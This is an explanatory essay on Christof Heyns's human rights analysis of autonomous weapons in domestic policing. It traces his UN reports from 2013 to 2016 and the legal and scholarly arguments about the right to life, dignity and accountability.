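# Christof Heyns on human rights and autonomous weapons in domestic law enforcement

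## How the question moved from war to policing, 2010-2015

An autonomous weapons system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Most of the debate about such weapons has concerned war. In *Human rights and the use of autonomous weapons systems*, Christof Heyns (2016) asked what human rights law implies for their use in domestic law enforcement, where the state uses its powers to keep order and protect the public outside the conduct of hostilities. He concluded that AWS without meaningful human control should have no role there. Meaningful human control roughly means that a person is involved enough in a use of force to really decide on it and be answerable for it. States and lawyers still disagree about exactly what it requires.

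Heyns (1959-2021) was a South African professor of human rights law at the University of Pretoria. He was the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions from 2010 to 2016, and from 2017 until his death he sat on the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that oversees the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The UN Human Rights Council appoints special rapporteurs to examine a country or a theme and report back. UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights* explains that they are not UN staff and are unpaid. Their recommendations do not bind states. Heyns's theme was unlawful killing by any means, so police shootings, death sentences and drone strikes all came under it, and he wrote about riot police and military robots in the same years.

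### Remote-controlled, automatic, autonomous

The US Department of Defense and the advocacy group Human Rights Watch both endorsed the definition of an AWS given above, and Heyns (2013) adopted it in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* for what he then called "lethal autonomous robotics". Such a robot has sensors that register its surroundings, a processor that computes a response and a device, such as a gun, that carries out the response. With a remote-controlled weapon, such as an armed drone, a person at a distance decides on every shot and is "in the loop". With an AWS, people are "out of the loop" because they set the goals and switch the machine on or off but do not pick the individual target.

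Supervised autonomy lies between the two, with a person "on the loop" who watches and can override the machine. Heyns doubted that this override would always be meaningful. He wrote that if the machine completes its processing in nanoseconds and the supervisor has no practical access to the information behind it, the human is in fact out of the loop and the weapon is autonomous.

Heyns also distinguished autonomous from automatic systems. An automatic device, such as a household appliance, works in a structured and predictable environment. An autonomous one can function in an open environment where circumstances change, so its actions may be hard to predict. A street during a demonstration is an open environment. Heyns added that "autonomy" in a robot means nothing like free will or moral agency.

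### Two starting points on killing

The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law, is based on the assumption that the two sides will try to kill each other's fighters, and it limits how they do so. The rule of distinction forbids attacks on civilians. The rule of proportionality requires commanders to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack. Within those limits, a soldier may shoot a sleeping enemy fighter unless the fighter has surrendered or is out of action through wounds.

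A police officer who shot a sleeping suspect would almost always be killing unlawfully. International human rights law, which governs what states owe to people under their authority, starts by prohibiting arbitrary killing, and anyone who kills for the state must justify it by what the particular person was doing. According to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* (2014), the killing must be necessary to protect life, a last resort and proportionate to the threat. Proportionality means something different here than in the law of war, because the officer weighs the force against the danger this person poses and does not consider military advantage.

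Amnesty International explained in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015) that the human right to life continues to apply in armed conflict, though the law of armed conflict generally determines which killings there count as arbitrary. The same machine can therefore satisfy one body of law and violate the other. In 2013 Heyns thought that an AWS might comply with the law of armed conflict in some settings, such as when it only returned fire on a traditional battlefield, but not in others, such as when it had to tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes. Police work often poses problems of the second kind and rarely resembles a traditional battlefield.

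### From the Human Rights Council to the arms talks

Philip Alston, Heyns's predecessor as rapporteur, had raised the subject in a 2010 report. He asked for urgent attention to robotic technologies, "especially but not limited to uses for warfare", but gave no detail about the other uses. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a chapter that collects the rapporteurs' writings on these weapons, includes the report.

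Heyns presented his report to the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013, telling it that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter" (UN News, *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*). He called on every state to declare a national moratorium on the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of lethal autonomous robotics until an international framework existed, and he wanted a panel of experts to propose one. In the report, he acknowledged that robots do not act out of revenge or panic, that they can keep a digital record of what happened, and that future ones might immobilize a person whom a soldier would have killed. But he also pointed to their weak grasp of context and the difficulty of finding anyone to hold responsible. He considered the overriding question to be whether it is inherently wrong to let a machine determine who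 dies, however well it performs.

Nearly all of this was about war. Heyns gave twelve paragraphs to the use of the weapons in armed conflict and four to their use by states outside it. In those four he observed that drones were already being used beyond recognized battlefields, and that a government could use autonomous weapons against demonstrators or domestic enemies. He wrote only one sentence on ordinary policing, stating that the weapons would have difficulty meeting the stricter requirements of human rights law and so created a particular risk of arbitrary killing. He did not yet explain which requirements he meant, or why they would be harder for a machine to meet.

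Twenty states spoke in the debate that followed. Several, including France, the United Kingdom and the United States, wanted to take the subject to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular arms, such as blinding lasers. By November 2013 the CCW's members had already agreed to hold a meeting of experts the following May, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014), by the coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of organizations seeking a ban.

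Heyns had brought the subject to a body with authority over human rights in both peace and war, but within six months the main negotiations had moved to the CCW, which does not cover riot policing. Amnesty International pointed out that Article 1(2) of the treaty excludes "internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots". In 2001 the member states had agreed to apply the treaty to civil wars as well as wars between states, but no further. In a 2016 report to the General Assembly, which *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems* also reproduces, Heyns said there would be "a clear protection gap" if the Human Rights Council did not deal with these weapons in law enforcement.

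Meanwhile, Heyns's work was turning towards the police. In September 2013 he warned that some states might want armed drones for border patrols, operations against organized crime and crowd control. In *Police use of force*, Casey-Maslen recalls a meeting of legal experts that Heyns convened in Geneva in February 2014 to prepare a report on police force, which also covered drones and autonomous weapons. That report appeared in April. Most of Heyns's 2014 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* argues for bringing national laws on police force into line with international standards. On autonomous weapons, he asked the Council only to remain engaged.

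Human Rights Watch went further on 12 May 2014, the day before the CCW experts met, when it published *Shaking the Foundations* with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. In *Keep 'Killer Robots' Out of Policing* (2014), it described the report as the first detailed assessment of the risks of fully autonomous weapons in law enforcement. It conceded that these weapons did not yet exist, but expected that local police could use them for crime fighting and riot control, and that security forces could use them against political opponents. Its central argument was that no programmer can prepare a machine for every situation, because each condition for a lawful killing requires a qualitative assessment of the specific situation, and the number of possible situations is infinite. It argued that a machine would be prone to kill arbitrarily in a situation nobody had foreseen.

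That argument depends on a forecast by roboticists, cited by Human Rights Watch, that machines were highly unlikely to develop human-like judgment in the foreseeable future. Human Rights Watch acknowledged that defenders of the weapons expected near-human judgment to be possible in principle. Progress in the technology could weaken this part of the case, but it would bear less directly on two further objections in the same study, that victims would have nobody to hold to account and that killing by machine offends human dignity. Human Rights Watch recommended a treaty banning the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons for any purpose, with national laws to match.

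Heyns addressed the CCW experts on 15 May, speaking in a personal capacity. According to Wareham, he urged the delegates not to ignore human rights law, which applies at all times and complements the law of armed conflict. He called meaningful human control a "useful starting concept" and said it was equally important to raise the matter in human rights bodies. Mexico agreed that the weapons could appear outside armed conflict. The United States held that the law of armed conflict was the relevant framework because it governs the legal reviews that states carry out on new weapons under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 only partly supports this reasoning. It concerns means of warfare, but it requires a state to check them against any rule of international law that binds it, including rules in human rights treaties.

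The 2016 article grew out of this talk, as Heyns acknowledged in a note to the article. A month after the talk, he told an interviewer, in the Institute for International and Comparative Law in Africa's *Prof Christof Heyns placed the issue of autonomous weapon systems* (2014), that he "may have underestimated the speed" with which highly autonomous weapons would reach law enforcement. He said his next report would deal with their use by the police "because it is coming".

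### The August 2014 report on police weapons

*Extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2014), which went to the General Assembly, covered four topics, one of which was new weapons in law enforcement. Heyns began that topic with less lethal weapons such as tear gas, rubber bullets and electric shock devices, which are meant to stop or disperse people without killing them. He welcomed them in general because they give an officer an alternative to a gun. But they sometimes kill, and he feared that police would take the label "less lethal" as permission to use them without asking whether they needed that much force at all. He relied on the principle, which returns in the 2016 article, that technology that allows a state to moderate and monitor its force more finely also raises the standard to which others may hold it.

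He then turned to what he called the depersonalization of force, the growing distance between the person responsible for force and its release. His examples were commercial products:

- The Skunk Riot Control Copter, a drone from the South African company Desert Wolf, was meant to control unruly crowds without endangering the lives of protesters or security staff.
- Chaotic Moon Studios, an American firm, was developing a drone that could fire an 80,000-volt dart at an intruder or a fleeing criminal.
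- The Shadowhawk, from the American company Vanguard Defense Industries, could carry grenade launchers, a 12-gauge shotgun or a taser with a range of 100 feet.

Heyns expected police and private security firms to use unmanned weapons to control crowds, pursue prison escapees or big game poachers, and guard prisons, borders and pipelines.

By Heyns's own account, very little of this technology was autonomous. He did not describe any of the three drones as selecting its own targets, and he stated in a footnote that AWS were not yet in use. He reported that Brazil and the United Arab Emirates used autonomous robots to monitor crowds, but he did not describe them as armed. He also mentioned a German system that releases tear gas when an intruder ignores a warning, which looks automatic by his 2013 definition. Amnesty International's *Ban killer robots before their use in policing puts lives at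 risk* similarly reports that the robotic police weapons companies were offering or developing were remotely operated or fired automatically when touched. It also cites a media report that a Texas sheriff's office bought a Shadowhawk in 2011, at first for surveillance only.

The evidence from 2014 shows a trade in remote-controlled police weapons. That this trade would lead to autonomous weapons was a prediction. The evidence for the products is also thin. Heyns's footnotes for the three drones cite the news site RT and the website Prison Planet, and such reports are better evidence of what makers advertised than of what police forces did with the products. His legal questions did not depend on wide use, however. He pointed out that the Human Rights Council has an explicit duty to help prevent violations, and prevention has to start before a weapon is in use.

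The turn to policing also explains why Heyns dropped the word "lethal". He had written of "lethal" robots in 2013, and the CCW still used the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems". In the August report, Heyns wrote that, on reflection, the word restricted the discussion unduly because it left out the less lethal weapons that police would be likely to use. Heyns (2017) added the technical reason that an autonomous weapon is a platform, which its owner can fit with a rifle or with something less lethal.

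Lawyers distinguish a weapon that someone uses unlawfully from one that is unlawful in itself, or *per se*, as biological weapons are, however careful the user. Remote-controlled drones are not considered unlawful *per se* in war. In the report, Heyns asked whether they should be accepted as readily in policing, where the state faces people under its protection rather than enemies, and where officers have a much stronger duty to consider each case, including the intentions of the person in front of them. He added that unmanned systems generally cannot capture anyone. He called for "serious consideration" of whether unmanned systems in law enforcement, and AWS in particular, could be lawful weapons at all, with lethal or less lethal force, but he did not answer the question.

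Heyns made two procedural recommendations. The first was that the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights should convene experts to examine how human rights law applies to less lethal and unmanned weapons in policing and private security, and then propose to the Human Rights Council a way to fill any gaps. The second was that the various UN bodies, including the CCW and the Council, should adopt one coherent approach to AWS that covered war and law enforcement, and lethal and less lethal weapons. He was more direct when he presented the report in October. According to the Institute for International and Comparative Law in Africa's *A drone is not a cop* (2014), he said that even a drone under human control can hardly do what police officers are supposed to do, such as help people in need, and that weapons whose computers determine the use of force make matters worse.

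### Amnesty International's answer

Amnesty International answered the question that Heyns had left open. In 2014, it asked the CCW experts for a prohibition that would include less lethal robotic weapons, in and out of armed conflict (Amnesty International 2014). In its April 2015 briefing, it declared the use of AWS in law enforcement fundamentally incompatible with human rights law and called for a ban on their development, transfer, deployment and use. If states would not agree to a ban, it wanted them to adopt Heyns's moratorium and extend it to less lethal weapons. It complained that many governments treated AWS as purely military, although states use weapons of war in police operations and often give soldiers police work.

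The demand to include less lethal weapons is the easier part to dispute, because Heyns himself had acknowledged in 2013 that a robot might immobilize someone whom a human would have shot. Amnesty argued in the press release accompanying the briefing that police work involves more than choosing a weapon. An officer can calm a confrontation, refuse an unlawful order, or raise and lower the level of force to minimize harm, and a robot could do none of this by itself. A robot that fires only electric darts would still lack those abilities, and the darts could kill.

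By 2016 Heyns's position was narrower than Amnesty's in one respect. He rejected only autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control, and accepted that machine autonomy can enhance human autonomy where people keep that control. He also held that the reasons for concern are stronger in law enforcement than in war, because police officers have a duty to protect the public and because decisions about force under human rights law require more personal involvement than decisions in the conduct of hostilities.

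## The right to life argument in the 2016 article

Heyns based his case against fully autonomous weapons in policing, meaning those without meaningful human control, partly on the officer's duty to protect the public. Because the public includes the suspect as well as bystanders, an officer has to look for a way to end the danger that leaves everyone alive.

His other reason was that decisions to use force in policing need more personal judgment than decisions in combat. In *Defending the Boundary*, a study of weapons that guard borders and perimeters, Brehm (2017) observed that the law of armed conflict leaves room for "categorical" killing, in which soldiers attack people for belonging to a category such as enemy combatants. A machine's ability to recognize that category reliably would settle much of whether a soldier may lawfully attack, but little of whether a police officer may use force,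 because the officer must judge what a particular person is about to do and whether anything short of force would prevent it.

Human rights law, unlike the law of armed conflict, contains no specific limits on particular weapons. Spagnolo (2017), in *Human rights implications of autonomous weapon systems in domestic law enforcement*, cites the 2016 article for this point. The case against an autonomous police weapon therefore has to rest on the general rules on force and whether a machine could satisfy them.

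### The tests for police force

A killing that fails any one of those tests is arbitrary. Heyns had collected the rules in his April 2014 report to the Human Rights Council, drawing on human rights treaties, court decisions and two UN documents. The documents are a code of conduct for police, which the General Assembly adopted in 1979, and the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms, which a UN congress on crime adopted in 1990. Neither is a treaty, but many states have endorsed them and Heyns treated both as authoritative.

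The first requirement is a *legal basis*, meaning a national law that the public can read, that authorizes the force and that meets international standards. A machine does not need to perceive anything to meet this requirement, but its programmers need a sound law to work from. Heyns looked at the legislation of 146 countries and found that many laws used vague phrases, such as "use such means as are necessary to effect the arrest". Without a further limit, such a law lets an officer shoot a fleeing thief, and a programmer who followed it would build a machine that did so too.

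Force must also have a *legitimate objective*. For lethal force, the only one is to save a life or protect someone from serious injury. To judge this, a machine would have to understand what a confrontation is about, such as whether a man breaking down a door is a burglar or is trying to reach a child in a burning house.

*Necessity* has three parts, which Heyns took from the international lawyer Nils Melzer:

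- Qualitative necessity means that the police cannot avoid potentially lethal force if they are to achieve the objective. A machine would have to predict whether talking, waiting or a warning would work instead.
- Quantitative necessity means that they use no more force than the objective requires. A machine would have to estimate how a particular person will react to a particular amount of force, and it would need milder options than a gun.
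- Temporal necessity means that the person presents an immediate threat, "a matter of seconds, not hours". A machine would have to read intention from movement, for example when a hand goes into a jacket.

The Basic Principles require police to try non-violent means first, as far as possible, and then to increase force gradually. An officer often learns whether persuasion will work by trying it, so a machine would need to be able to negotiate as well as observe.

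Heyns thought that lawyers often overlooked *precaution*, the duty to prevent a situation in which someone has to decide whether to shoot. His example was *McCann and Others v the United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1995. British soldiers in Gibraltar had shot three members of the IRA, the Irish republican armed group, in the mistaken belief that they were about to set off a bomb. The Court accepted that the soldiers had acted in good faith and held that their shooting did not in itself violate the right to life, but that the United Kingdom had violated it by controlling and organizing the operation poorly. If the same reasoning is applied to an AWS, it matters how people decide where to station it, what information to give it and how to stop it. The machine would also have to detect that a plan was going wrong and back away from a confrontation.

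*Proportionality* compares the harm that force does with the good it achieves. Heyns pictured necessity as a ladder and proportionality as the limit on how far up police may climb, even if only a higher rung would achieve their aim. For firearms, Basic Principle 9 sets that limit. Police may use them against people to defend against an imminent threat of death or serious injury when less extreme means are insufficient, and may use them with intent to kill only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life".

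Heyns derived the protect life principle from this and called it the "guiding star" of the right to life. Under this principle, the police may take a life intentionally only to save another life. They may not kill to disperse a protest, arrest a suspect or protect property. If they can stop a harmless thief only by killing, they must let the thief go. To apply the principle, a machine would have to identify the life in danger, assess how likely the suspect is to take it, and determine whether both assessments are certain enough to justify killing.

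The last test is *non-discrimination*. Police sometimes use more force against certain ethnic groups, and states have a duty to combat this. A machine would have to estimate the threat a person poses without being influenced by their ethnicity, including through indirect signs such as clothing or neighborhood. A single incident will rarely reveal such a bias, so someone would have to compare many incidents.

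Deciding whether force is lawful is harder in a crowd. Heyns noted that a few violent protesters do not make a whole demonstration violent, and that firing indiscriminately into a crowd is never lawful. A machine would have to determine who threw a bottle, and whether that person still posed a danger, while hundreds of people moved around.

### From tear gas to a gun

The German tear gas system in the August 2014 report is a simple case for applying the tests. It releases gas when a person ignores a warning and goes further into a restricted area. In a hypothetical example, the system guards a warehouse at night. A sensor detects someone inside the fence, a loudspeaker plays a warning, and the system releases gas if the person moves five meters closer to the building.

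A published law could authorize the system, and keeping intruders out can be a legitimate reason for limited force. Necessity is more difficult, because the sensor registers movement after a sound but not that the person is deaf, speaks another language or is running from an attacker. A guard could ask, and might settle the matter by talking or by locking an inner door. The system also uses the same dose for a frail old man as for six strong burglars, although Heyns insisted that even less lethal force must be the minimum each case requires.

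He also warned that tear gas can be deadly when it collects in a confined space or starts a stampede. Precaution would therefore require the owner to keep the device out of closed rooms and arrange for medical help. Proportionality depends on what the intruder is doing, and the device cannot tell a trespasser from an arsonist. It does best on non-discrimination, because a motion sensor does not detect ethnicity. In a given case, the gas may well be lawful if the owner has planned carefully and the intruder is the kind of person the owner expected, but the device cannot check who the intruder is.

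If a gun replaces the gas, the system fails the legal test, because Basic Principle 9 then applies and crossing a line does not in itself threaten anyone's life. If the warehouse is empty, there is nobody to defend. Brehm argued more generally that replacing human guards with a machine also removes the danger to those guards, and with it a key justification for deadly force. Detecting movement more accurately would not help, because movement alone does not show that anyone's life is in danger.

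Brehm drew on European Court judgments about several real arrangements that resemble this one. East Germany placed mines and automatic-fire devices along its border. Although the population knew where the forbidden zone was, the Court found that these devices, together with orders to "annihilate border violators", flagrantly infringed human rights. In *Paşa and Erkan Erol v Turkey*, a boy followed his sheep into a minefield around a security post and lost a leg. The Court did not dispute that the mines protected the post, but it held that fencing and warning signs were not enough to keep civilians out. Brehm concluded that human rights law does not completely exclude automated killing zones, but the state would have to keep out everyone the weapon might hit whom the state could not lawfully kill, which is rarely possible in practice.

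Cases from the buffer zone in Cyprus suggest that a sentry gun used in policing would need sensors that detect much more than a weapon. According to Brehm, the authorities must still judge whether lethal force is absolutely necessary against an individual who ignores a warning, appears to carry a weapon or wears an enemy uniform. Spagnolo reported that the SGR-A1, a sentry gun that South Korea has used on its border with North Korea, can issue spoken warnings and recognize a person who drops a weapon and raises both hands. Commentators and its maker, Samsung, disagree about whether it can decide to fire on its own. Recognizing surrender is useful in war, where an enemy who has not surrendered is usually a lawful target, but in policing a person who has neither surrendered nor threatened anyone still has a right to live.

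### Would a more capable machine pass?

In August 2014 Heyns doubted that AWS could determine the permissible level of force, because of their limited understanding of human intentions and "the subtleties of human behaviour". In 2017 Spagnolo cited the 2016 article on how difficult such decisions would be for a machine, and thought it reasonable to doubt that robots would be able to assess necessity and proportionality. Both were assessing the technology of the time, and AI has since improved so much that their assessments don't indicate what a machine can do now.

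The fair comparison for autonomous weapons is with police officers, who also make fatal mistakes. Heyns cited an estimate that law enforcement officials killed 21,000 people worldwide in 2011, lawfully or unlawfully, about one in 25 of all violent deaths. If autonomous weapons killed fewer people by mistake than officers do, the right to life would seem to support using them.

Akkuş (2022) followed this line of thought in *Positive Human Rights Obligation of States*. States have a duty to choose weapons that suit the situation, and Akkuş did not consider AWS indiscriminate by nature, because an owner could fit them with interchangeable, less lethal weapons. The difficulty is whether the software can tell when lethal force is permissible. On this view, the state would have met its duty if a machine could judge this as a person would, for example by shooting a terrorist who is about to detonate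 a bomb and harming nobody else.

Akkuş also considered the duty to train officers. In *Nachova and Others v Bulgaria*, the European Court had said that training must teach officers to judge whether using firearms is absolutely necessary, with regard to respect for human life as a fundamental value. Akkuş accepted that an algorithm cannot value life. Supporters of AWS could reply that a machine would behave acceptably without understanding why life matters if it were programmed to use force only when a person could lawfully do so.

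Akkuş's own conclusion is unclear. In the article's abstract, Akkuş states that AWS cannot comply with the state's positive duties under the right to life, but in the final section, that existing case law does not suggest they will be unable to comply. That section also says AI could take "tens of years" to develop the necessary awareness of a situation, so Akkuş may have meant that AWS could not comply yet but might later. That would support a moratorium better than a permanent ban, and a forecast from 2022 is weak support even for a long moratorium.

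The soldiers in *McCann* did not violate the right to life by firing, because they sincerely but mistakenly believed that a bomb was about to go off. Akkuş saw no reason why courts could not extend this standard of honest and reasonable belief to machines that perform as well as people, though it is not obvious how they would do so. A court can ask whether a machine's estimate was reasonable on the data it had, but a motion sensor seems to have nothing equivalent to sincerity, and it is unclear what sincerity would mean for a more sophisticated system.

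Brehm's objection to AWS does not depend on how accurate they are. Brehm argued that the law requires someone to consider the particular person and circumstances, whereas the designers of an AWS decide beforehand what will trigger it. Brehm quoted the 2016 article, in which Heyns complained that algorithms determine the release of force "in advance, on the basis of hypotheticals", when no emergency makes the decision unavoidable. Brehm also relied on *Kakoulli v Turkey*, one of the Cyprus cases, in which the European Court expected those using force to remain able to assess all the circumstances. Brehm concluded that, outside the conduct of hostilities, a person must be continuously and actively engaged in every use of force.

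This argument is strong against a sentry gun that fires at any warm, human-shaped object, but weaker against a machine that could take in new facts as they emerged and reconsider. Police officers also follow rules that others wrote in advance, and their decisions are individual because they apply those rules to what they see. If a machine could do the same, Brehm's conclusion would also need the premise that a human being has to make the judgment. The case law does not clearly establish that premise. The European Court was dealing with guards, mines and automatic guns, none of which combined autonomy with discernment, and Akkuş found no existing human rights decision that requires a person to be present when the choice to use lethal force is made. Heyns argued separately, on the basis of dignity, that even a better machine should not decide.

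In the 2016 article, Heyns imagined an AWS that uses facial recognition to shoot a hostage-taker who is exposed for a split second, when a human sniper would be too slow. Brehm, who quotes the passage, left open whether such a system could be lawful, because it would operate within very narrow limits of time and place and under constant human supervision. The example is arguably consistent with Heyns's thesis, because people on the scene would already have judged that this particular man was about to kill and that nothing else would stop him. The machine would choose only when to fire. If the same machine patrolled a city looking for hostage-takers, it would shoot without that human judgment.

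### Planning, monitoring and surveillance

A state's duties under the right to life begin before a weapon fires and continue afterwards. Spagnolo applied these duties to AWS according to the degree of human control. Where a person supervises the machine, the relevant rule comes from *Osman v the United Kingdom*, under which a state is responsible if it knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified individual and failed to act. A supervisor who sees that the machine is about to endanger someone must therefore stop it. The state must plan the operation and train the supervisor so that the supervisor can realistically do so.

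Spagnolo thought that if nobody supervises the machine, the state would have to monitor constantly whether it was working properly. He considered it excessive to require states to follow every machine from the start of its design, but he expected them to review the ones they own. Such monitoring could catch a faulty sensor or a program that fires too readily, but it would do little to help someone whom a properly working machine had just misjudged.

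The state must investigate after a death, and Heyns stressed that failing to do so properly is itself a violation of the right to life. Akkuş thought an AWS could make investigations easier because it could carry a recorder that let people audit its decisions. But a recording of what the machine did does not always explain why it did it, and Akkuş held that the state would breach its duty if nobody could explain the decision. Chengeta (2016) warned in *Can robcop serve and protect within the confines of law enforcement rules* that AWS threaten victims' right to a remedy because they make it difficult to hold anyone responsible.

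Spagnolo also pointed out that improving the machines would intrude on the privacy of everyone they watch. To judge whether force is necessary, an AWS needs detailed information about the place and the people in it. More information is desirable from the standpoint of the right to life, because it makes the machine less likely to kill the wrong person. But collecting it would involve screening people in advance, most of whom have done nothing wrong, through mass surveillance and automatic data processing.

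Surveillance that limits privacy can still be lawful if a clear and accessible law allows it, its aim is legitimate and it is proportionate. But in *Szabó and Vissy v Hungary* the European Court found against a law that let the government intercept masses of data without reasonable guarantees for individuals. Spagnolo argued that states using AWS would have to strictly regulate what the machines collect. He was particularly concerned about constant patrols, because a government could cite law enforcement to justify watching people indefinitely.

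The data could also bring discrimination into decisions about force. Spagnolo cited a 2016 investigation by the news organization ProPublica, which reported that software used to predict reoffending in American criminal cases was biased against black people. He thought the risk of discrimination would be high if similar software guided AWS. A flaw in shared software could affect people wherever the police use it, rather than only those who meet a particular prejudiced officer.

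However, *Global Perspectives on Addressing Police Misconduct with Robocops* (2026) argues that robots could make policing more objective and reduce misconduct by limiting face-to-face encounters, provided that police use them ethically. This is plausible for a robot that takes a report or checks a license plate, because it avoids an encounter that might turn violent. The argument is harder to apply to a machine that decides whether to shoot, because the machine's objectivity would depend on the same data and predictions that worried Spagnolo.

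## Dignity, accountability and human control in the 2016 article

Heyns would not have let a police robot decide whether to use force, even if it had unbiased data and judged danger better than any officer. In the 2016 article, he named dignity, life and bodily integrity among the rights that fully autonomous weapons put at risk. According to Shany and Shereshevsky's *Programmed to Obey* (2025), a study of autonomous weapons in war, he argued in the article that the right to life protects a dignified life rather than mere survival, and requires a human to deliberate before using a weapon.

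The second point matters in practice because dignity has a weak standing as a separate right. Heyns noted in 2017 that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights mentions dignity only in passing and that the European Convention on Human Rights does not recognize it as a right, although the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights explicitly does. If dignity is part of the right to life, a victim's family could rely on it under any of these treaties.

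### Why a machine should not decide

Heyns made the dignity argument most fully in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, a 2017 article that develops ideas from the one on policing. He started from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea that human rights entitle everyone to equal concern and respect. Heyns took this to mean that others must take each person seriously as a separate and irreplaceable individual. In his view, a machine cannot do this because it does not understand what a life is worth or what it means to end one. It treats a person who meets its criteria as an object to destroy. That person also cannot appeal to an opponent's humanity. Such appeals often fail, but Heyns thought it mattered to people that one might succeed.

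Heyns was also concerned that letting a machine decide to use force may diminish the people in whose name the state acts, because dignity includes making moral choices and answering for them.

The dignity argument does not depend on anyone dying, so it can extend to less lethal force. In his August 2014 report to the United Nations General Assembly, Heyns wrote that using unmanned systems, even less lethal ones, against striking mine workers could easily look like "less than human treatment". Strikers want an employer or a government to listen to them. If a drone pepper-sprays them, they have nobody in front of them to talk to, and they may conclude that the authorities see them as a nuisance.

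However, the example is also an argument against weapons that Heyns was prepared to accept. He was writing about unmanned systems in general, including remote-controlled drones. A drone piloted from a nearby office would probably humiliate the miners just as much, because they would still have no officer facing them. If weapons under meaningful human control are acceptable, as Heyns held in 2016, the dignity objection has to be about who makes the decision, not whether an officer is present.

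Heyns drew on other areas of law for that narrower objection. Human rights lawyers widely regard a mandatory death penalty as a violation of the right to life, because the legislature decides in advance that everyone who meets certain criteria must die, and the judge cannot consider a lesser punishment. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the defense minister to have a hijacked airliner shot down, partly because this would violate the dignity of the people on board, even if it saved others on the ground. In both cases, legislators had decided about a category of people before any real emergency forced them to. Like Brehm's objection, this comparison is weaker against a machine that could weigh each case as it arose.

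Heyns's comparison with judges would apply to that machine too. He imagined a computer whose rulings lawyers could no longer tell from a human judge's, and suggested that people would still not accept its rulings as justice. This argument relies on intuition, which may change as people get used to machines. Heyns also acknowledged that people in combat, unlike those in court, are responding to an emergency, and the same is true of a police officer facing a gunman.

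### Whether it matters who decides

Heyns argued that the manner of death matters, in response to the objection that the victim is dead either way. He pointed out that international law prohibits some methods of execution, such as stoning, even if one assumes that the death penalty itself is lawful. But he conceded in the same note that a rocket kills in the same way whether a person or a computer launches it. His better answer was that people's dignity suffers while they are alive, because they know that a machine may one day select them as a target. This applies well to policing, since people in a neighborhood patrolled by armed robots would live with that knowledge every day.

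The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller has criticized arguments that rest on human compassion. According to Shany and Shereshevsky, he insisted that anyone who counts the times soldiers show mercy must also count the times they show none and intentionally kill civilians. Shany and Shereshevsky add that if a soldier and a programmer both direct force at the same lawful target, it is not clear what makes the soldier's decision morally better.

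Shany and Shereshevsky therefore base the objection on choice instead of compassion. The law of war permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not oblige them to, so a soldier can always hold fire, even on a whim. They cite George Orwell's account of how, in the Spanish Civil War, he did not shoot at an enemy who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. If an AWS fires whenever the law allows, nobody on either side can believe that the outcome is still open. Shany and Shereshevsky consider this belief part of human dignity, because people need to feel that choices shape their lives. Soldiers' cruelty does not refute this argument, though it remains a drawback of letting them choose.

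In policing, the argument from choice is more persuasive for the striking miners than for the hostage-taker. Under the protect life principle, police may kill only to protect life, so an officer who spares a hostage-taker may be abandoning the hostage. Soldiers have more room for mercy, because their lawful targets need not be threatening anyone. Police officers do, however, have a great deal of discretion over lesser force. They may let a protester finish a speech or give a drunk man time to calm down before arresting him. A drone that sprayed or shocked people whenever the law allowed could be much harsher than the officers it replaced.

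Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledged that designers might one day build a weapon that imitates human restraint, and that this would weaken their case. They saw few signs that states planned to build one.

### Who answers for a machine's mistake

Heyns regarded accountability as the second component of the right to life, alongside the prohibition of arbitrary killing. If nobody can answer for a wrongful death, the state violates the right a second time. He applied this view to autonomous weapons at an expert meeting of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in March 2014. His paper in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014) covers police violence as well as war.

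An officer who uses excessive force may face prosecution or discipline, and the state may have to pay compensation. But it makes no sense to punish a machine. Heyns therefore looked at the people in what he called the "wider loop", who make the weapon, buy it and switch it on:

- The person who deploys it has usually committed no crime without a guilty state of mind. It is hard to expect that person to foresee what is unforeseeable, or to understand the technology in detail. Commanders can be responsible for the people under them, but that rule does not currently extend to machines.
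- Each programmer normally writes only part of the software, which may also have non-military uses.
- The manufacturer might be liable for a defective product, or even guilty of a corporate crime, but courts had hardly tested either possibility for such weapons.
- The state can owe compensation, but it cannot be criminally responsible.

Heyns was concerned with accountability for the normal, authorized use of autonomous weapons. Blame is easy to assign when someone programs a machine to cause a disaster, but in normal use each person involved could point to another and say that the machine did it. Even if the law did assign responsibility, judges might sympathize with these people. He feared that if the law spread responsibility over everyone involved, nobody would really bear it. He concluded that using autonomous weapons without clear accountability would be unlawful.

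At the same meeting, Peter Lee of the University of Portsmouth argued instead that if a machine replaced the crew of an armed drone, the crew's moral responsibility would be added to that of everyone above them, up to the prime minister. Legislators could apply this idea to policing by making a police chief answer for every injury that a robot caused. Victims would then have someone to sue, but the law would also hold the chief responsible for injuries outside the chief's control, contrary to Heyns's principle that "accountability follows control".

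The problem begins with remote-controlled weapons. When Heyns presented the August 2014 report, he warned that as officers become less personally involved in using force, it becomes less clear who is responsible if something goes wrong (Common Dreams, 2014). An AWS removes officers further from the use of force. Heyns added in 2017 that people can judge whether a human decision was right or wrong, but only whether a machine's decision was effective. The natural response to a wrongful killing might then be to improve the software, without anyone having to justify the death to the bereaved family.

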